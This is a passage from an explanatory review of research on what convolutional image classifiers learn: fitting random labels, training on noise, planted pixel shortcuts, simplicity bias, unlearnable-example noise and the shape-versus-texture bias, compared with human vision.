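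The CNN had never seen a negative during training, so this failure doesn't prove that it cannot use shape. Hosseini and colleagues therefore trained the network on ordinary images of all ten digits and negatives of nine. It then recognised 97.7% of the negatives of the remaining digit. A fully connected network scored 0%, as did the CNN without batch normalisation. This suggests that convolution helps a network generalise to negatives of a new digit, but isn't enough alone.

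The researchers also tested whether training on noise would have the same effect. When they trained a CNN on ordinary digits, random images and the negatives of those random images, its accuracy on negative digits stayed at about 30%. Another network, trained on letters, negative letters and random images, scored only 10% on negatives of the random images, which is chance level. A CNN can thus learn to recognise letters and digits with their brightness reversed, but it can memorise noise images without learning anything that helps it recognise their negatives.

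But a CNN showed no preference for the human interpretation of negatives when Hosseini and colleagues trained it on ordinary digits and wrongly labelled negatives. A negative 3 counted as a 4, a negative 4 as a 5, and so on. The network learned this rule just as well as the correct one, with 99.5% accuracy on new images of both ordinary digits and negatives. Both rules use smooth, local patterns, so a preference for such patterns would do little to make a CNN treat a shape and its negative as the same thing.

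## Useful features learned from noise images and random labels

A network that has fitted random labels can only guess at the categories of new photographs. Its earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a category. The features could describe the image well even though the choice of category is a guess.

### Benign memorisation

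In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues looked for useful features in CNNs that had memorised random labels. They divided each network into an encoder, which contains the convolutional layers, and a projector, a small fully connected network that turns the encoder's features into category scores. Their test had four steps.

1. Train the encoder and projector together until they fit all the random labels.
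2. Remove the projector and stop changing the encoder's weights.
3. Compute the encoder's features for every training image, and attach the correct labels to them.
4. Classify each test image by the labels of the 20 training images whose features are most similar to its own.

The encoder never learns from the correct labels, so a high score means it already gives similar features to photographs of the same kind of object. The table shows the scores for ResNet18. With data augmentation, the network trains on altered copies of the photographs. The program crops each one at random, mirrors it, changes its colours or turns it grey, and blends it with another photograph.

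| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 40.6% | 16.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 42.7% |
| Correct labels | 83.6% | 50.5% |
| Correct labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 68.2% |

Without augmentation, memorising the random labels ruined features that had been moderately useful before training. The damage was greatest in the later layers, while the score for features from the network's first stage fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%. The result also depends somewhat on the test. A linear classifier trained on the encoder's final features got 29.8% right, well above chance but below the 43.8% for an untrained encoder.

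With augmentation, the network again fitted every random label, but its features became far better than those of an untrained network. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorisation. Only the projector learned the random labels. The encoder's features were almost useless for predicting them, while the projector's layers were poor at predicting the real categories. Training took much longer than usual. Neither the loss nor the features improved for about 3,000 passes through the data, and then both improved quickly.

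Zhang and colleagues had also flipped and rotated images in one of their random-label experiments, but they reported only how well the network fitted the labels. Some networks in random-label studies may have learned better features than their outputs suggested.

### Why altered copies make a difference

Augmentation usually helps by giving the network more examples of each category, but a control experiment by Anagnostidis and colleagues showed that this can't be the reason here. Instead of making altered copies of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, they matched each photograph with 50 others from the same real category and gave all 50 its label. The features scored 82.7% with correct labels but only 12.4% with random ones. Ordinary altered copies of 1,000 randomly labelled photographs gave 54.7%.

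The researchers attribute this to the network's limited capacity. When they gave every altered copy its own random label, the labels became harder to fit as the number of copies grew, and eventually the network failed to fit them within 980,000 training steps. If all copies of a photograph share a label, the network can save capacity by treating them alike, because it then has to store only one label per photograph. This doesn't work for different photographs of one category. If 50 photographs of dogs have the label "frog" and another 50 have the label "ship", a network that treats all dogs alike can't fit both groups.

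A piece of algebra from the paper makes the incentive visible. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the label. For several copies of one image,

average loss = variance of the outputs + (average output − label)².

If the label is 1 and the network outputs 0.2 and 0.8 for two copies, the average loss is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. This is the sum of the variance of the outputs, 0.09, and the squared difference between their mean and the label, 0.25. Only the second term depends on the label, so lowering the variance makes the network treat the copies alike whether the label is right or random.

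Anagnostidis and colleagues also measured this directly. They divided the typical distance between the features of two altered copies of a photograph by the typical distance between the features of different photographs. The ratio was 0.87 before training and 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation. After training with augmentation, it was 0.68 for random labels and 0.69 for correct labels. Stronger alterations and more random categories both gave better features, the latter because fewer unrelated photographs shared a label.

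Tolerance of cropping, mirroring and changes of colour resembles the tolerance of human vision for changes in viewpoint and lighting. However, the network learned this tolerance from training on alterations that the researchers chose because people know them to be harmless. The architecture may have influenced which part of the network learned it. Anagnostidis and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned most of the tolerance because a convolutional network has a better inductive bias for it than the fully connected projector.

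### Filters that match the statistics of images

Training on random labels can also have a useful effect without augmentation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found this effect in the network's first layer, where the filters come to reflect the statistics of the images.

A filter that covers just two neighbouring pixels is enough to show what this means. Suppose that the brightness of each pixel has a variance of 1 and that the correlation between them is 0.9. Then

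(x₁ + x₂) / √2 has a variance of 1.9, and

(x₁ − x₂) / √2 has a variance of 0.1.

These two combinations are the principal components of the data, the directions in which the pixel values vary most and least. Maennel and colleagues proved that if the data follow a bell curve, training on random labels gives the filters the same principal components as the data, on average over many training runs. The proof relies on symmetry. The filters' random starting weights and the random labels favour no direction, so any direction that training favours must come from the data.

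The filters of a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10 closely matched the principal components, even though photographs don't follow a bell curve exactly. They also matched when the labels were correct, probably because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about the category. The filters' weights tended to spread out most along directions in which the patches varied moderately, so they did not simply copy the variances of the data.

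When the pixels of noise images are independent and equally variable, however, the data vary by the same amount in every direction. The theorem then implies that, on average, training gives the filters no preferred direction.

To find out whether the matching helps, Maennel and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled photographs and then on different photographs with either correct or new random labels. Training tends to enlarge a network's weights, which can by itself speed up later learning, so they shrank the weights of most networks back to their original size before the second task. The networks usually learned the second task faster after this pretraining. In a small CNN, replacing the pretrained filters with random ones that had the same variances and correlations gave nearly the same speed-up, so the benefit came from general statistics of the images rather than anything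 the network had memorised about particular photographs.

Filters can be useful even when they are calculated from the images alone, without random labels. Using such filters in three convolutional layers raised accuracy on new photographs from 31% to 40% after 100 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the advantage had shrunk to 56% against 53%.

Pretraining on random labels sometimes slowed later learning. VGG16 learned its second task faster after pretraining with five random categories, but more slowly after pretraining with 50 categories and larger starting weights. In the slower network, many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they output zero for nearly all new photographs, which reduced the network's usable capacity. Making a layer wider reduced the problem. Both pretrained networks ended up less accurate on new photographs than a network without pretraining.

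### Recovering real categories from wrong labels

Most mislabelled training sets contain some correct labels. Arpit and colleagues found that a network trained on such a set becomes less accurate on new images as it memorises the wrong labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) asked whether the network loses what it had learned or merely stops using it.

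They read the features from a hidden layer after training. For each label, they calculated the principal components of the features of all training images with that label. These components define a flat space, such as a line or plane, though usually with many more dimensions. The method assigns a new image to the label whose space makes the smallest angle with the image's features. The method uses the same faulty labels as the network.

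In one experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced 80% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with random ones. The CNN classified about 25% of new images correctly, while their method, using features from one of the CNN's layers, classified about 75% correctly. For a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the network's accuracy was 34% and the method's was over 80%. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, and four levels of label corruption, the method was more accurate than the network in every case except ResNet18 with 20% of the labels replaced. Several standard methods of reading the features did about as well as theirs.

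The proportion of correct labels may explain this. A random replacement is correct one time in ten, so 28% of the labels are still right and each wrong category accounts for 8%. Among the images labelled "coat", coats are therefore more than three times as common as any other garment. A method that summarises all the images with a given label can benefit from this, whereas training pushed the network to fit the wrong labels too.

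This advantage disappears when all the labels are random, because each category then makes up 10% of the images with any given label. In that case, Ketha and Ramaswamy could recover the real categories only by supplying the correct labels after training. Accuracy was then 95% on handwritten digits, 69% on clothing and 4% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. These figures alone are weak evidence that training on random labels produced the useful features, because random starting weights can also give useful features. The untrained ResNet18, for example, reached 40.6%.

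The researchers also used their method to relabel the training images and then trained the networks a little further. Some became much more accurate on new images, while others barely improved. Ketha and Ramaswamy point to a similar puzzle in some experiments on smell and vision in rodents, where scientists could predict the right answer from an animal's neurons more reliably than the animal chose it.

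### Training on structured noise

All these experiments used real images. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) instead first trained a network on images generated by random processes, without category labels. They trained it to give similar features to two altered crops of the same image and different features to crops of different images. They then fixed its weights, trained a linear classifier on its features for labelled ImageNet photographs, and tested the classifier on new photographs.

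The main comparison used a 50-layer CNN, with 1.3 million generated images of each kind.

| Images in the first stage | Accuracy on ImageNet (1,000 categories) |
|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 4.4% |
| "Dead leaves": overlapping circles, triangles and rectangles | 20.0% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
| Patterns that strongly activate a network trained on dead leaves | 28.5% |
| Random textures with some statistics of photographs | 35.3% |
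| Output of an image generator with random weights | 38.1% |
| All of these kinds except fractals | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

The fractals came from earlier research on pretraining without photographs. The image generator had not been trained on photographs either, but Baradad and colleagues had chosen its filters and other settings so that its images contained edges and a natural balance of coarse and fine detail.

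These collections contain structured noise, in which neighbouring pixels are related and an image may contain edges, regions or even simple shapes. In the noise images discussed so far, every pixel was drawn independently. Such images would probably be much less useful for this kind of training, because two crops from different parts of one image have no more in common than crops from two different images. A network could match two crops of the same image only where they overlapped, by recognising individual specks.

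Baradad and colleagues tested which properties of the training images helped, using a smaller network and 100 ImageNet categories. An untrained version of the network scored 21%. Training on textures with a natural balance of frequencies raised accuracy to 31%, and adding more natural colours raised it to 37%. Accuracy reached 40% when the textures also had a realistic mixture of strong and weak contrasts at several scales and orientations. The exact balance of frequencies mattered little as long as it was roughly right.

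Variety mattered more than realism. Collections that covered more of the range of real photographs tended to give higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), even when many of their images looked nothing like photographs. Some computer-generated scenes looked realistic but were too similar to one another. The collections were few and differed in several ways at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of each property.

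Training on structured noise occasionally worked better than training on photographs. On pictures of house numbers, the smaller network scored 67% after training on images from a generator with ordinary random weights, compared with 44% after training on ImageNet. This may be because recognising digits depends less on natural colours and textures than recognising animals does.

The developing brain may also learn from structured noise. Baradad and colleagues note that waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth and are thought to help train mammals' edge detectors. A human visual bias that is present at birth could therefore still result partly from a kind of training.

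### When fitting arbitrary data is more than memorisation

Photographs keep their regularities when their labels are random, so a network can memorise the labels and still learn something general about the images. The 76.2% for ResNet18 shows how much it can learn when augmentation favours such learning. The perfect fit alone does not show that the whole network has only memorised.

The same reasoning gives little support to the idea that a network learns useful features from independent random pixels. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) reports that networks can learn, as well as memorise, when trained on pure Gaussian noise. But the paper defines learning by patterns in the training images and treats success on new images separately. Its test checks whether a second classifier can recover the original labels from the network's features more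 easily than shuffled labels. A network that had only memorised the original labels could pass, because its features would separate the images by those labels.

Step 4 of the argument from noise, that CNNs learn noise images easily, therefore still describes memorisation. A network that fits randomly labelled photographs, however, may have features that suit real objects. These features don't necessarily describe shape. CIFAR-10 photographs of the same category often share colours and textures, and a nearest-neighbour score can't separate these cues from the object's outline.

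## Planted patterns and invented objects

Training a network on noise images cannot show whether it would rely on objects rather than speckle, because the images contain no objects. A better test puts two cues in every training image, such as an object and an arbitrary mark, either of which is enough to predict the category. After training, the experimenter separates the cues, for instance by giving an aeroplane the mark that used to go with horses, and checks which cue the network uses to classify the image. This is close to a direct measurement of inductive bias, because the network could have classified every training image correctly using the object, the mark or both.

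### Marks added to photographs

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, ran this test on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, using three kinds of mark. Salt-and-pepper noise turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, with the exact share depending on the category. Additive noise changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount from a narrow range whose centre depended on the category. The third mark was a single pixel whose position and colour varied a little around values typical of the category.

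The researchers trained two CNNs, VGG16 and a 101-layer ResNet, and tested them on new photographs with their own category's mark, another category's mark or no mark. Most results appear only in graphs, so the table describes them in words. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Mark on the test photographs | Salt-and-pepper | Additive noise | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | nearly perfect | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
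| From another category | at or below chance | reduced | at or below chance |
| None | near chance | near chance | near chance, somewhat better for ResNet |

Accuracy below chance is stronger evidence that a network follows the planted pixel than accuracy at chance. A network that guessed would still be right 10% of the time, but one that always followed a misplaced pixel would never be right. With additive noise, the networks did worse on photographs with no mark than on photographs with the wrong one, so they seem to have needed some mark to give a sensible answer.

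The networks in the table had learned to classify ImageNet photographs before they were shown any marks, but networks that started from random weights behaved much the same. Dropout, batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights did not change the pattern of results.

People find it difficult to tell the salt-and-pepper masks apart, but the number of altered pixels is a strong cue to the category. In an image of 50,176 pixels, 3% is about 1,505 pixels and 6% is about 3,011. If the ten categories were evenly spaced across this range, neighbouring ones would differ by about 167 altered pixels, while the random variation within a category has a standard deviation of only about 46. In the original 32 by 32 images, the difference would be only 3.4 pixels and the standard deviation 6.6, making the mask a much weaker cue. Malhotra and colleagues did find a much weaker signal from the original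 masks at that size, and making the masks more distinct restored the networks' dependence on them. The networks were therefore sensitive to how well the mask predicted the category.

### Rarer marks and earlier training

People might ignore a stray pixel because they already know what an aeroplane looks like. To give a network similar experience, Malhotra and colleagues first trained VGG16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching nearly 90% accuracy, and then continued training with each category's pixel added to its photographs. Accuracy fell to 0% when they gave the photographs another category's pixel, and to near chance when they left the pixel out. The network had lost most of what it had learned about the objects, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting.

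In another experiment, only three of the ten categories had a planted pixel. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the photographs themselves, again with nearly 90% accuracy, but did not do the same for the three marked categories. When the researchers removed the pixel from those three, accuracy on them fell below chance, probably because every training photograph without a pixel had belonged to one of the other seven categories.

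The researchers also varied how often the pixel appeared. When 90% of the training photographs contained a pixel, VGG16 classified about 70% of unmarked test photographs correctly, compared with about 90% after training without added pixels. Accuracy rose as the pixel became rarer, but had not fully recovered when 70% of the training photographs contained it. A penalty on large weights, which should favour more general solutions, made performance worse.

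Malhotra and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network selects features by their predictive power. Another explanation could be that photographs with the pixel soon stop contributing much to training. With the usual loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the right category's score is the network's probability for that category minus 1. When that probability is 10%, the slope is −0.9. Once the pixel has raised it to 99%, the slope is −0.01, and the photograph has almost no further influence on the weights. A network trained with the pixel in 90% of the photographs may therefore learn about objects mainly from the 5,000 without it. Training another network on those 5,000 alone would show how much of the drop from 90% to 70% comes from having fewer useful photographs. This does not explain why a network that could already recognise the objects lost that ability.

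### Fixed edge detectors

Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, respond to edges and bars of a particular orientation and width. Neuroscientists usually model them with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out towards the sides. For vertical stripes, the weight at position (x, y) is

e^(−(x² + γ²y²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πx/λ + φ),

where λ is the distance from one stripe to the next, φ shifts the stripes sideways, σ sets the size of the pattern and γ its elongation. Rotating the pattern gives the other orientations.

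The first layer of a trained CNN often contains filters like these, along with others that have no known counterpart in the cortex. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of VGG16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters (eight orientations, four shifts and two elongations). They based the range of filter sizes on measurements in macaques and trained the rest of the network on 32 by 32 pixel greyscale photographs.

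When the filters' stripes were four or five pixels apart, the network's accuracy was nearly the same whether the salt-and-pepper noise or the single pixel was right, wrong or missing. Additive noise still had some effect, but accuracy stayed well above chance. A Gabor filter sums many pixels, so an edge along its stripes changes many terms of the sum in the same direction, while a stray pixel changes only one. The salt-and-pepper result may also be partly due to image size, since the original masks were already a weak cue in images this small.

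Accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped from around 95% to around 70%. Part of the loss may come from removing colour and allowing only one stripe width at a time. Malhotra and colleagues argue that the rest shows how much ordinary CNNs rely on fine detail that people ignore or can't see. Measuring that remainder would require a network with colour and filters of several widths.

The fixed filters restrict the network by discarding information that later layers can't recover, but they don't give it a preference for shape. The researchers acknowledge that the network would use any planted cue broad enough to pass through the filters. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that some human biases come from this kind of restriction early in the visual system. *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust* (Malhotra, Evans and Bowers, 2019), a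 shorter report of the same work, notes that the cortex develops its orderly arrangement of edge detectors even in animals with no visual experience.

### Invented objects

Photographs of aeroplanes give people an advantage over a new network because they have seen aeroplanes before. The experiments in *Feature blindness* avoided this by using invented objects. Each was a figure made of 30 to 55 small coloured patches, grouped into one long and four short bars, or segments. There were five categories, each with its own arrangement of segments, which the researchers counted as its shape. Every category also had a second feature, which differed between experiments:

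- a patch of a certain colour at a certain place (Experiment 1)
- the colour of one segment (Experiment 2)
- the average size of the patches (Experiment 3)
- the colour of the whole figure (Experiment 4).

Each experiment had two versions, with 25 participants in each. In one version, shape and the second feature both predicted the category perfectly. In the other, a fifth of the training images had their segments scattered at random, so shape predicted the category in only 80% of images, while the second feature still predicted it in all of them. Participants saw 300 training images for one second each, guessed the category and were told whether they were right. Between blocks of training, they classified new images without feedback. The CNN, a 50-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, trained on 2,000 images until its loss stopped falling.

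Four kinds of test image distinguished the possible strategies. In "conflict" images, the shape came from one category and the second feature from another, and answers matching the shape counted as correct.

| Learner relies on | Both cues agree | Conflict | Only shape | Only second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | chance |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
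| Both | high | medium | high | high |

In the first three experiments, people followed the pattern in the top row. When both cues were present and equally predictive, their average accuracy ranged from 70% in Experiment 1 to 89% in Experiment 4. When they had only the patch, segment colour or patch size, accuracy was between 20% and 24%, close to the chance level of 20%. Accuracy on the second feature alone was still between 18% and 24% when shape was made less reliable, even though the second feature was then the better predictor.

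The colour of the whole figure was the exception. When it was as predictive as shape, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When it was more predictive, 7 relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour. Hardly anyone used both, and nobody switched from one to the other during the experiment. In this task, people therefore preferred features of the whole figure, and shape was one of these.

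The CNN, by contrast, favored the second feature. When shape and the second feature were equally predictive, the network learned something about shape in the first three experiments, but it did better with the second feature and followed it when the two conflicted. When the second feature was more predictive, the network used it almost exclusively. Two other CNNs, VGG16 and AlexNet, showed the same pattern.

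For comparison, the researchers wrote a statistical model that had no prior preference for either cue and counted how often each feature occurred with each category. It learned both cues, and in Experiments 2 to 4 it chose the category indicated by shape in about half of the conflict images when the cues were equally predictive. People chose the shape category more often than this model did and the CNN chose it less often, so the CNN had a bias of its own in these images.

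### Features that people could not learn

People may have overlooked the segment colours and patches only because the shape was easier to notice. In Experiment 5 there was no consistent shape, and each of four groups of ten people had a single useful feature to find in 500 training images.

| Useful feature | People's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.67% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.40% |
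| Colour of one segment | 21.47% |
| Place and colour of one patch | 17.47% |

The CNN learned all four features with high accuracy. The people given the last two features showed no measurable learning, even though there was no shape to distract them.

In Experiment 6, the researchers gave new participants more help by telling them which feature mattered, showing them two examples and leaving each image on the screen for three seconds. They also offered a larger bonus for good performance. Ten people worked with each of the three harder features. Those with patch size again did better than chance, but those with segment colours or single patches did not. Poor eyesight was not the reason, since people in a pilot study could point to where a particular patch had been with a typical error of a quarter of its width.

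The images contained enough information to solve the task quickly. Each image in the segment task has five colours, one of which identifies the category. If the other four are drawn at random from the 15 palette colours that identify no category, each has about a 24% chance of reappearing in the next image from the same category, so on average about one of the four does. After a third image, an average of only about 0.2 of them have appeared every time. A learner with perfect memory could identify the right colour from three or four images per category, and the participants had about 60.

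The participants would have had to keep several colours in mind and compare them with those in earlier images, while new categories kept arriving. *Feature blindness* suggests that this exceeded their working memory. An earlier version of the paper also suggests that people look for features that need few mental resources and carry over well to new examples. This resembles the explanation that Tsvetkov and colleagues gave for people's failure on noise. Here, though, people had only five colours to learn in the end, so they had the space to store them but lacked the capacity to find and connect them.

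Some of the difference between people and the CNN may come from unequal practice, since the network went through its training images many times. The researchers accept that some people might switch to the more predictive feature with much more training. But from the start of training, the CNN leaned towards the second feature and people leaned towards shape. People also kept their preference when there were 450 training images and each image appeared for only a tenth of a second.

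### A network trained to prefer shape

The participants' lifelong experience may have favoured shape more than the CNN's training on ImageNet did. So the researchers repeated the simulations with a 50-layer ResNet that had already learned a shape bias from training on specially altered photographs.

This network made better use of shape when the cues were equally predictive, and in some cases it learned both cues. When the second feature was more predictive, the network relied mainly on that feature, as before. The researchers then froze the first 49 of the 50 layers and trained only the last. The network still relied mainly on the more predictive feature, although the training images were now harder to fit.

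The last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers supply, so the fixed layers must have kept information about colours, sizes and single patches throughout the training for shape. That training made the network rely on shape for the categories it was learning, without making it blind to other features. People's earlier experience, or whatever they are born with, had a more lasting effect. A different kind of training might still produce a similar blindness in a CNN.

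### Simplicity bias

One explanation for the networks' choices is simplicity bias, the preference for simple rules described above. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that it leads networks to take shortcuts. In their example, a network has to tell white swans from bears. Colour alone gives the right answer except for polar bears. Shape would work for polar bears too, but requires a more complicated rule.

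They define how simple a feature is by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that feature. The following four examples have two features, and either one predicts the label.

| First feature | Second feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first feature needs one cut, at 0. The second needs two, at −½ and ½, because the examples labelled +1 lie between the others. In the linear model used above for QR codes, the average of label times feature determines the first training step. This average is 1 for the first feature and (0 + 0 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0 for the second, so the second feature's weight doesn't change. A larger network could learn the second feature, but by the time it might start to, the first feature has already made the loss small. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for networks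 with one hidden layer. Training gives large weights to the simple feature and leaves the complex feature's weights close to their random starting values.

Their experiments gave the same result for several types of network. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 always above a truck. Four CNNs learned to rely on the digit alone. Swapping the photographs did not change their predictions, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

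Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. Shah and colleagues gave fully connected networks one simple feature that could correctly classify at most 95% of examples and many complex ones that could each correctly classify all of them. The networks used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they seem to have memorised most of the exceptions, which can help a network keep a shortcut instead of learning a better rule.

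These results fit the planted pixel, but they explain less than they may appear to. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence came from partly artificial images because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. Nobody can readily count the straight pieces needed to recognise the outline of an aeroplane. Without an independent measure of simplicity, calling a cue simple because networks learned it would be circular.

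Simplicity also depends on the learner. The colour of one segment was easy for the CNN but nearly impossible for people, who found the shape easy. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) applies the same idea to groups of images. It argues that a network can perform worse on one group just because that group's images are more complex for it, even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no obvious shortcut.

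### Protective noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used the same effect to help people who publish photographs but don't want companies to train on them. In *Unlearnable Examples*, they developed noise that keeps a network from learning what the photographs show. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

The noise is created by alternating between training a network and adjusting the noise to lower the network's loss. Adversarial images are instead adjusted to raise the loss. When all photographs in a category have the same noise, a new network can reduce its loss by learning the noise, and learning anything else would reduce it little further. An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with this noise added classified 16.42% of clean test photographs correctly, compared with 94.95% after ordinary training.

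A fixed random pattern for each category also worked, but only late in training. After about 15 passes through the data, the network could still recognise clean photographs, so someone who stopped training then would defeat the protection. The network had learned about the photographs before it came to rely on the pattern, so CNNs do not always learn a planted pattern first. A faint one may take longer to learn than the objects.

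Later work supports the connection with simplicity bias. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) produces effective noise using only linear classifiers, and finds that the noise makes deep networks behave more like linear ones.

The protection is far from secure. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) shows that adversarial training can break the original method and proposes a stronger one, while *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as another weakness. Protection also matters less when a company has other, unprotected photographs. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16%, and adding the other half with existing kinds of noise raised this to 92.51%. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) also finds existing methods weaker on partly protected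 data and, like several recent papers, proposes a method meant to do better. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) describes an extension to image generators, in which the noise is intended to spoil the pictures that a generator produces after training on someone's photographs.

### The planted cue as a correct answer

A defender of CNNs can object that the networks learned the task they were given, which was to predict the labels, and the pixel predicted them. Nothing in the training data indicated that the aeroplane was the intended cue and the pixel an accident. An accuracy of 0% with a misplaced pixel means that the network perfectly applied a rule other than the one the experimenter wanted it to learn.

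The objection is strongest against the experiments with photographs, where the marks allowed nearly perfect accuracy and the objects about 90%. A learner with a moderate preference for shape could still choose the mark because it was more reliable. The 2019 report by Malhotra and colleagues allows for this by concluding that CNNs show no innate shape bias when a stronger cue is present. The 2020 paper omits that condition, so its conclusion goes further than those experiments can support.

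The invented objects answer the objection better, because in half of the experiments both cues predicted the category perfectly. The CNN could have used either, yet it still tended to use the one that people ignored. But equally reliable cues aren't necessarily equally easy to detect. The shape could appear in four orientations and anywhere in the image, whereas a colour looks the same in every orientation and position. A CNN might use shape if the other cue were harder for it to detect.

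Being correct is also different from being human-like. When shape was the weaker cue, people made the worse choice for the task by relying on it. Someone who used shape alone and guessed when there was none could get at most 80% + 20% × 20% = 84% of the training images right, while using the second feature would have given 100%. The human preference for shape lowers accuracy in such an experiment, but it is useful wherever an object keeps its shape while its colours and small details change.

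## Shape against texture in networks trained on photographs

Ordinary photographs contain competing cues, such as the shape of a cat's outline and the texture of its fur. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reported that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that such networks rely mainly on texture.

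### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. They kept only pictures that all four of their CNNs classified correctly. They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the results has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Shape and texture came from different categories in 1,200 of the 1,280 combined images.

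Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The CNNs, which had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, chose among the same categories. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a 50-layer ResNet on these images in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Out of every 1,000 images, the network chose the shape's category for 117, the texture's category for 484 and some other category for 399. Its shape bias is therefore 117 / (117 + 484) = 19.5%.

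In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the CNNs had biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and pick the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

The score can rise without a network getting any better at using shape, because the formula leaves out the 399 other answers. Hermann and colleagues trained one network to work out how far a photograph had been rotated, and then retrained only its last layers to classify objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on object categories throughout. The two networks gave shape answers about equally often (14.2% of images against 13.5%), but the rotation network scored higher because it gave fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%).

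The strength of the texture bias also depends on how the images are made. It was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues tested the CNNs on object silhouettes cut out of sheets of texture.

A low score also doesn't show that a network was biased towards texture before training. The experimenters who planted marks in photographs knew how well each mark predicted the category. Nobody has comparable figures for shape and texture in ImageNet. If texture predicts the category better there, a network with no initial bias could learn to rely on it.

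### The training photographs as a cause

Geirhos and colleagues tested this possibility by repainting every image in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved the outlines, but the textures no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original images.

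A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested it on repainted images, the figure was only 10.0%. Ordinary photographs therefore contain enough local detail for a network to do fairly well without comparing distant parts of an object.

Hermann and colleagues looked for more natural remedies than repainting. They first examined random cropping, which sometimes leaves as little as 8% of a photograph, so a crop may contain plenty of fur but only a fragment of the animal's outline. When they trained the networks on the centre of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and that of VGG16 from 11.2% to 15.8%.

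They then went back to random crops and altered half of the training images in other ways. Blur alone raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 to 25.2%, colour changes to 25.8% and random noise to 30.7%. Rotating the images by quarter turns had no effect (19.4%). The table shows the results of combining the changes, with each row adding to the one above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
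|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour changes added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops cover at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Each alteration applied to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

This time the network did make more use of shape, giving the shape answer for 38.3% of all images, up from 11.7%. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, which suggests that texture helps tell ImageNet's categories apart. Many of these are dog breeds with similar outlines.

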